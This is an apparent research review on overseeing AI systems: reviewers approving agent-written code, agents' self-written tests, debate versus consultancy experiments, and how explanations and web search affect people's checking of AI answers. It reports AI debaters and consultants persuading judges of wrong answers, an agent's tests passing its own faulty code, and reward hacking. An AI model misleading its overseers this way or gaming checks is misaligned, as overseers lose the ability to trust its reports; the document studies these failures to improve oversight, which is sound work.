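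The most relevant test compared whether approval was better predicted by the date or by a reviewer's experience, meaning the number of reviews they had done. Approvals should rise with the date if better agents caused the increase, and with experience if habituation did. Yu and colleagues found that experience predicted approval and the date added little. But the two effects are hard to separate, because experience and the date rise together for any one person and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer.

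Later records suggest that the decline was not universal. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. The extra rounds suggest more scrutiny, though they might also mean that the AI-written code had more problems.

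The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. The developer didn't write the code and may well spot its bugs, but they did write the instructions and are less likely than an outsider to notice mistakes in them.

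The field data therefore show that reviewers in the 2025 records approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more bugs. To find out whether its own reviewers are missing more, a team could plant known bugs in a few agent-written changes each month, remove them before release, and track how many the reviewers catch and how many correct changes they reject. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. Both measures take little effort and would be sensible even if the code has improved.

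### Tests as a partial redo

Running tests is an easy way to redo part of the work. A test shows what the code does with a particular input, which someone reading the code would have to predict. The result doesn't depend on the agent's description or on how tired the reviewer is, and a computer can often repeat hundreds of tests in minutes after every change. In the hotel example, a reviewer who enters a stay of three nights at £100 will see the mistake at once, without noticing the missing division in the code.

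A test redoes only part of the investigation because it covers only the inputs someone chose, while a machine-checked proof can cover all of them. A test also needs an expected answer, which comes from someone's understanding of the rule.

If the agent that wrote the code also writes its tests, it will base the expected answers on the same understanding. An agent that misread a £150 nightly limit as a limit on the whole bill might test one-night bills of £200, which the software should flag, and £100, which it should not. The code passes both tests. The agent may even test a bill for three nights at £100 and record that the software should flag it, so the faulty code passes that test too.

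Such tests can still catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended. If the agent had typed "less than" instead of "more than", both of its tests would fail. The error correlation between an agent's code and its tests is likely to be low for slips and high for misunderstandings. If the agent fills in the expected answers by running its own code, the tests no longer catch slips either, because they will pass even when the code is wrong.

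Tests catch misunderstandings when their expected answers come from a separate source, such as the travel policy. The tests in Zietsman's experiments caught even the bugs that every AI reviewer had missed because their answers came from such a source. People who can't program can supply these answers. For example, anyone in accounts can say that three nights at £100 are within the limit.

Passing tests can also make reviewers less careful. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, developers could see the tests alongside the code, and some who missed a bug said they had assumed the tests covered every special case. One engineer in the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues said they glanced at AI-written code for anything absurd and otherwise relied on the tests. Another developer thought that AI-written code might pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". Khojah and colleagues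 also cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, which found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That makes sense if someone else wrote the tests, but if the same agent wrote both, any misunderstanding behind the code may also be in the tests.

A reviewer with little time can start by comparing a few of the tests' expected answers with the policy. If a test's expected answer is that the software flags three nights at £100, the reviewer can spot the misunderstanding without reading the code. If no test covers a stay of several nights, the reviewer can add one.

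## Can a judge who sees only arguments reach the right answer?

A code reviewer who distrusts an agent's description can read the code, but other overseers can't check the primary evidence because there is too much of it or they lack the training to follow it. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means supervising a system that knows or can do more than its supervisor.

Researchers study this question by giving the evidence to one or two experts and withholding it from a judge, the person or weaker AI model that must decide which answer is right. The judge can only review what the experts say, so these experiments show how well reviewing works when the judge cannot redo the investigation.

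### How consultancy and debate work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories are invented.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer:

1. The researchers pick one of the two answers at random and tell the consultant to defend it. The consultant, who has read the story, is therefore arguing for the wrong answer half the time.
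2. The judge, who has not read the story, sees the question and both answers and says how likely each one is.
3. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters, of which 500 may be quotations. The software highlights text copied from the story, so the judge knows that those words are genuine.
4. The judge asks questions, revises the probabilities, and either requests another round or stops.

In debate, two experts read the story and defend opposite answers. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns answering each other and the judge. Each gets half as much space as the consultant, so a round is the same length in both set-ups.

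Judges scored log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who says 90% and stops at once scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round is unlikely to change it.

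### The hidden-passage experiments

Early experiments with short debates found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers produce one argument for each answer, with up to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could also look at the story, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

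*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments help judges when each argument is followed by a rebuttal. Judges had up to five minutes. Those who saw only quotations were right 75% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

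Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and let the exchange run for as long as the judge wanted. Most of their debaters belonged to a university debating team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. The models wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word.

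| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw no arguments, and their AI judges were right 48% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who had read the stories would get about 92.5% right, so judges who saw only a debate came fairly close.

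GPT-4 did not fit the pattern in 2023, apparently because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues got their models to argue more persuasively and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If that still holds for today's much stronger models, a lone AI advocate is now more likely to mislead a judge than these figures suggest. But developers had trained the models in the experiment to be honest, which may have given the side with the correct answer an advantage.

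### How an opponent exposes an omission

In the expense example, an agent that wants the salesman found guilty can leave out the email approving his hotel. The manager could ask whether anyone had approved the stays, but she would have to think of the question, and the agent could answer with another receipt.

This happened often in the story experiments, where dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the same folder has a strong reason to show the judge the email.

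The advantage came from having someone with an interest in the other answer choose some of the quotations, not from showing judges more of the story. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%.

These judges saw a little more than arguments, since every verified quotation is a small piece of primary evidence. They were more like the manager who can open a few linked receipts than the one who has only the agent's reasoning. Khan and colleagues used an AI judge to test how much the quotations contributed. Accuracy fell when the experts argued without quotations and was highest when they gave only quotations, because the expert with the wrong answer could use explanations to mislead. The workers in Parrish and colleagues' study had also benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments.

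Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even a verified quotation can mislead. The software can confirm that the words "hotel approved" appear in the folder, but the judge must still work out whether they refer to the right trip.

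### Debates without a hidden passage

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing arguments alone. They collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or merely funded research into them and lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its own knowledge, with no source text and no check on quotations. Participants were told not to look anything up, and chose an answer before and after reading its arguments.

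Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who consulted a single AI, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates the benefit, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. In two of the other experiments, people also answered after reading a debate and before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a real improvement, though about two in five people still answered incorrectly. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison with the story experiments, but a judge who can't verify any of the facts has much less evidence to use.

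Weaker AI models gained little as judges, and some did worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers to be talked out of. Khan and colleagues' AI judges, by contrast, could not have known what happened in a story they had not seen. A developer who wants to replace human judges with cheaper models would therefore have to test each model on the kind of question it will judge.

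### Judges who already have an opinion

People are more likely to have prior opinions about COVID-19 than about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. They asked them to judge specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued as debater or consultant, citing reference sources. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

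Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%. Debate was clearly better than consultancy for the mainstream group, but for sceptics the gap was under five points and could be due to chance.

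One might expect debate to work by changing mistaken minds. The published percentages of both studies allow a count of how many people changed their answers in each direction:

| Study and set-up | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
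| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did in either study. Its advantage was that far fewer people gave up right answers. An opponent seems most useful for keeping a judge who already has the right answer from being talked out of it.

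That protection does little for people whose wider beliefs are wrong. Carro and colleagues first asked participants about each general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among people who got that wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, a large gain but still worse than guessing.

### What changes if the AI is usually right

In all the consultancies described so far, the researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and about half the time it was the wrong one. Michael and colleagues did this to make consultancy comparable with debate, where one side is always wrong. They also wanted to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings determine what a model learns to do. If the raters can't tell true answers from plausible false ones, training may reward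 a model for sounding right.

However, this design is a misleading guide to everyday oversight, because trusting an AI that is right nine times in ten is usually sensible, while trusting a consultant that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers.

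Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can estimate how often judges would be right with a more accurate AI. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. The table weights those two figures by how often the AI is right. Accuracy under debate stays at 70% throughout because we assume the judge does not know which side the AI favours.

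| How often the AI is right | Accepting every answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy matches or beats debate, and accepting every answer beats both. The crossover would be higher in the story experiments, because debate worked better there. The calculation also assumes that judges would treat a reliable AI as they treated this one. They would probably trust it more, and so accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

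An experiment with a mostly accurate AI supports the same conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time. GPT-3.5 had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. People who consulted it got 71% right, significantly fewer than they would have by copying its answers.

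Half of these participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Average accuracy can hide this benefit because an AI that is usually right makes few errors to catch.

Sensitivity (the share of wrong answers a judge rejects) and specificity (the share of right answers the judge accepts) are more useful to an overseer than average accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, consultancy has a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 84%, and debate has about 70% for both. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Accepting every answer would be more accurate overall than either method, but it would catch none of the errors. Judges would reject about 70 of the wrong answers after debates and 37 after consultancies, but they would also reject about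 269 of the 900 right answers after debates and 145 after consultancies.

Nearly four extra false alarms for each extra error caught is a poor trade-off if the judge's decision is final, but it may be a good one if a rejection only means that someone re-examines the evidence. In this example, debate would send about 340 of the 1,000 answers for a second investigation, and 30 of the 100 errors would still go undetected.

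The judge's confidence can also help reviewers decide which cases to reopen. Khan and colleagues set aside debate judgments made with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them. Confidence was a weaker guide in Carro and colleagues' experiments, which did not use verified quotations. Judgments made there with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time.

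### What both debaters can leave out

Debate exposes an omission only if the debater with the right answer notices the missing evidence and uses it. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, that debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. These were skilled human debaters working from a short story. An opponent has many more chances to overlook something in the folder of 2,000 expense claims.

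Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same things. Khan and colleagues used one model for both sides in their main tests, and Carro and colleagues did so in all their debates. In Zietsman's experiments with planted bugs, a model that missed a bug once nearly always missed it again. If an agent accuses the salesman because it did not see that the email mattered, a second copy assigned to defend him may not see it either. A different model or a person might do better, but an opponent limited to the same folder still can't quote the hotel's own books.

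A judge can also misjudge the evidence that does come up. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. Requiring a second round would easily prevent these early stops. The original proposal for AI debate required less of the judge, who had to check only one small part of the dispute. Theorists have since proved guarantees for some versions of debate under strict assumptions.

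Finally, the experimenters made sure that one of the two answers was right, whereas a real verdict can be partly right. The agent in the expense example judged 14 of the salesman's claims false. It was right about 12 of them and missed eight other false claims. In a debate about those 14, a good opponent might clear him of the two honest claims, but neither side has any reason to bring up the eight that the agent missed.

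## Does it help when the judge can examine the problem or search for evidence?

The judges in the story experiments could not read the story, so every fact they had came from an expert with an answer to defend. Overseers often have more information. A programmer reviewing an agent's work has the code, and the manager in the expense example may have the whole folder. Debate's advantage shrinks in these conditions, though one might expect it to grow because the judge can check what each side says.

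### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and judging without help on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Three of the sets had questions about an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

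When the article was hidden from the judges, most did better after a debate than with no help, as Khan and colleagues had found. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate added little when nothing was hidden. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge did worse.

Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because part of the earlier gain came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. If the manager has never seen the email approving the salesman's hotel, an opponent can help her just by quoting it. Once she has read it, the opponent has to point out something she had not understood, such as that the approval covers the week in dispute. The explanation fits the results, although questions about articles also differ from mathematics problems in other ways.

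Adding an opponent still had one benefit that average accuracy doesn't show. When Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the problem. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem. In consultancy, it then defends its solution to a weaker model acting as judge. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as critic. It reads the solution, says whether it agrees, and argues its case alongside the proposer. Neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In both set-ups, the judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

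The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", an F1 score combines two shares:

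F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are wrong. A judge who approves all of them is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 47%, because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge who rejects 60 of the wrong solutions and 40 of the right ones is 92% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 78%.

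The table shows results for five pairs of models. The shares of wrong solutions rejected are approximate and are calculated from the published error counts. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code, in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong solutions rejected, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
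|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 39% → 67% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 51% → 78% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 30% → 53% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 58% → 58% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 62% → 57% | 67% → 53% |

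In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges rejected far more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at judging solutions than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to read.

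Two programming problems show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree of linked points whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is five, but the program also accepted three. Without a critic, the Qwen judge tried the problem's examples and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic argued that the program's lower limit was wrong, the judge worked through a new case with three points and found the bug.

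In the other problem, the program printed 4 when the input was zero, although the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that a zero input would fail. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge had the code, the problem and a correct warning, but didn't use them to test the program.

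Neither unsuccessful pair met either condition, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately. The first condition alone may explain the results, because even a diligent judge gains little from a critic who knows no more than it does. In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so copying the critic's answers would have worked about as well. Checking the critic's claims should matter more when the critic is careless or dishonest, but these experiments did not test that.

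Telling a judge to check the code is not enough either. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code themselves. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69% to 77%. A judge following them had sometimes invented bugs, and once rejected a correct program for an error that the preceding line of code made impossible. But the gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler instructions, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted.

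A better judge also reduces the need for a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 rose to 81% in consultancy but stayed at about 84% after debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Most of the benefit came from one independent critique. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. With the Claude models, stopping after the critic's first statement roughly halved the cost per puzzle, from $1.55 to $0.76. Adding a second proposer to defend a separate solution did not provide the same benefit as a critic. On code, it made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

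Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The judges were all models, so people may respond to critics differently. The figures for checking come from a single AI reviewer whose labels no person had verified. The tasks also had answers that a computer could mark, whereas accusations of fraud rarely do.

Even automated tests can mark solutions wrongly. In earlier experiments on another set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates including the first and last, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs, and the judge's approval of them counted as a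 mistake.

These experiments measured single verdicts, not what a model learns when developers use them to train it. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks without doing what its developers wanted. The judges in that work could also see the solution. One set of instructions told them to ignore persuasive language and reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it.

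### Questioning an AI about an unfamiliar subject

Recchia and colleagues tested people instead of models, using an AI that was usually right. In their first study, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, each participant answered four questions, one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet, and then estimated again. The tutorial taught them to ask about specific facts and to restart the conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself.

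Participants chose the right answer 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the AI, which had scored 75%. The published counts imply that participants rejected about 38% of the AI's wrong answers and accepted about 82% of its right ones. These rates are almost the same as those for consultancy in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues.

The 38% overstates how well people detected errors. Participants were right in 72 conversations on questions that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong, but in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer. Recchia and colleagues found 40 in which the participant had exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies. That is about one in five of the AI's original mistakes. A more consistent model would give people fewer contradictions to find.

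Participants who first read the AI's arguments for both answers got 73% right overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Recchia and colleagues found a benefit where the AI was wrong, but they had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments seems mainly to have made people less deferential to the AI. The odds they gave its original answer rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. There was no clear sign that they got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

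These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people working with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's data to find out why. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

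If careful questioning had exposed the AI's mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to have produced more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy works well when people know things the AI doesn't, but the advantage will shrink as models learn more. Conversation length is only indirect evidence, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On reading-comprehension questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

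### Searching the web after seeing the answer

Participants in the first study could not look anything up. In the second study, 106 freelancers had web access and far more time. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation, earning $17.50 a question. They estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, estimated again, searched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual score was 75%.

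Participants who were given only the AI's answer got 74% right after searching for about 16 hours each. Another group also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, and got 73% right. Neither group was more accurate than if it had copied the AI's answers.

After searching, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. The last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Searching appeared to help by one measure, roughly doubling the odds that participants without the suggestions gave to the correct answer. But anyone who becomes more confident in an AI that is right three-quarters of the time will, on average, give better odds to the correct answer.

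Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. Participants may have trusted the AI's conclusion more each time they confirmed one of its claims, whether or not the conclusion depended on that claim.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options were identical except for one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose the option with *klaku*, saying that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its first two research suggestions were to look up those words, which could settle the question. The next two were to check the phrases for "At the funeral, I" and "can only", which appear in both options, so confirming them shows at most that the AI knows some Lojban.

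To test a verdict, a search must be likely to give a different result if the verdict is wrong. Suppose 95% of an AI's right answers translate a certain phrase correctly, and so do 90% of its wrong ones. Someone who is 75% sure an answer is right should become only 76% sure after confirming that translation. Several such checks can feel thorough while adding almost no evidence. The manager does the same thing if she opens the 14 receipts and confirms that they exist and come from real hotels, which would be true whether or not the salesman had cheated.

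The study doesn't fully establish that confirmation bias caused the drift, because everyone in the two main groups saw the AI's answer before searching. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, easily found web pages may also point to the wrong answer, in which case an unbiased searcher would have drifted too. Ten other people searched without seeing an AI's answer and got 73% right, but they were too few, and chosen too differently from the main groups, to settle the matter. Their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, while two others scored 58% and 50%.

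Other evidence suggests that seeing an AI's answer does harm when the answer is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. Given only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and online workers in 76%.

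### Whether to commit to an answer first

A judge who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's might be harder to sway. Research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that making people deliberate can reduce their overreliance on AI, although they like systems that require this less. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study gave an estimate first and still moved towards the AI's answer.

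Their first estimates were little more than guesses, equivalent on average to giving the right answer a probability of about 54%. Someone with no real opinion about Lojban has nothing to defend when an AI offers a reasoned answer, unlike a radiologist doing a blinded second read, who has examined the mammogram before learning the first reader's decision.

People seem less likely to change their first answer when they are more confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer that differed from the AI's. For each step up a five-point scale of confidence in their own answer, the odds that they switched to the AI's were 42% lower, after allowing for whether either answer was right. More confident people therefore tended to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Carro and colleagues' results point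 the same way. Participants who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more accuracy from debate, though the difference was not statistically significant. All of those participants answered first, so the results can't show what effect answering first had.

None of these experiments compared people who searched before seeing the AI's answer with similar people who searched afterwards. There is still a good case for searching first when the question is narrow, because the ten people without AI help were about as accurate as those who had seen its answer, and an independent answer can be compared with the AI's. If a person is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. The person could then investigate the remaining 38% further. Real mistakes will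 overlap, so agreement would be less reassuring than this, but people already influenced by the AI's answer lose much of the warning that disagreement would give them.

In Recchia and colleagues' study, hiding the answer until after the search would have taken no extra time, because participants were going to spend 20 minutes on each question anyway. In the expense example, hiding the answer would turn 42 minutes of checking into 100 hours of reading. A manager who doesn't have that much time could instead write down what would clear the salesman, such as a manager's approval or a hotel's corrected bill, before opening any of the linked receipts, and then search for that. Nobody in these studies tried this, but it would at least direct her search towards evidence that could change her mind.

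## Do explanations, sources and activity logs help people catch AI errors?

Most AI products give users more than a verdict but less than the full record of how the AI reached it. A chatbot adds reasons to its answer, a search assistant adds links, and an agent adds a log of the steps it took. This material is supposed to let users check the verdict in minutes instead of hours. In user studies, it has often made people more confident without making them much better at catching errors.

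### When an explanation lets someone check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It matters much less, they argue, whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached that answer. They judge success by complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

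Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a path may mean trying every turning, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. When answers are this easy to check, even a poor AI helps. In another example, a person working alone gets 80% of problems right and the AI gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't, together they get 82% right (the AI's 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

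Checking a path the AI has drawn through a maze can confirm that the maze has a path, but a line that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. The check also fails when the question calls for a comparison. If the AI must name the nearest of three exits, a valid path to the one it chose doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would help. Even then, a viewer could confirm that each path was open but would have to trust the AI that no shorter one existed.

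A sentence from a reliable encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but checking an AI's classification of a whole text may require reading more than the passage it highlights. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the critic's praise for the special effects. The praise is genuine, but the critic expresses disappointment in lines the AI did not highlight, so the classification is wrong.

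Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. They judged that it did in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, the results were already public when Fok and Weld classified the explanations, so the outcomes could have influenced their judgments. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that participants in one of the five successes, the study by Bowman and colleagues, may have relied mainly on their own knowledge. Experiments that Fok and Weld did not classify are a fairer test.

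### Explanations without the evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and settling each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The AI, GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and was right 78% of the time. Sixteen people worked in each condition:

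| What participants saw with the claim | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | – |
| The AI's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minutes |
| The ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |
| The AI's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

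When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than random guessing and significantly worse than people with no help. Across all claims, they got 74% right, slightly less than they could have expected from copying the AI's answers.

People who caught an error from the explanation alone most often said that the explanation had contradicted itself. In one case, the AI rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

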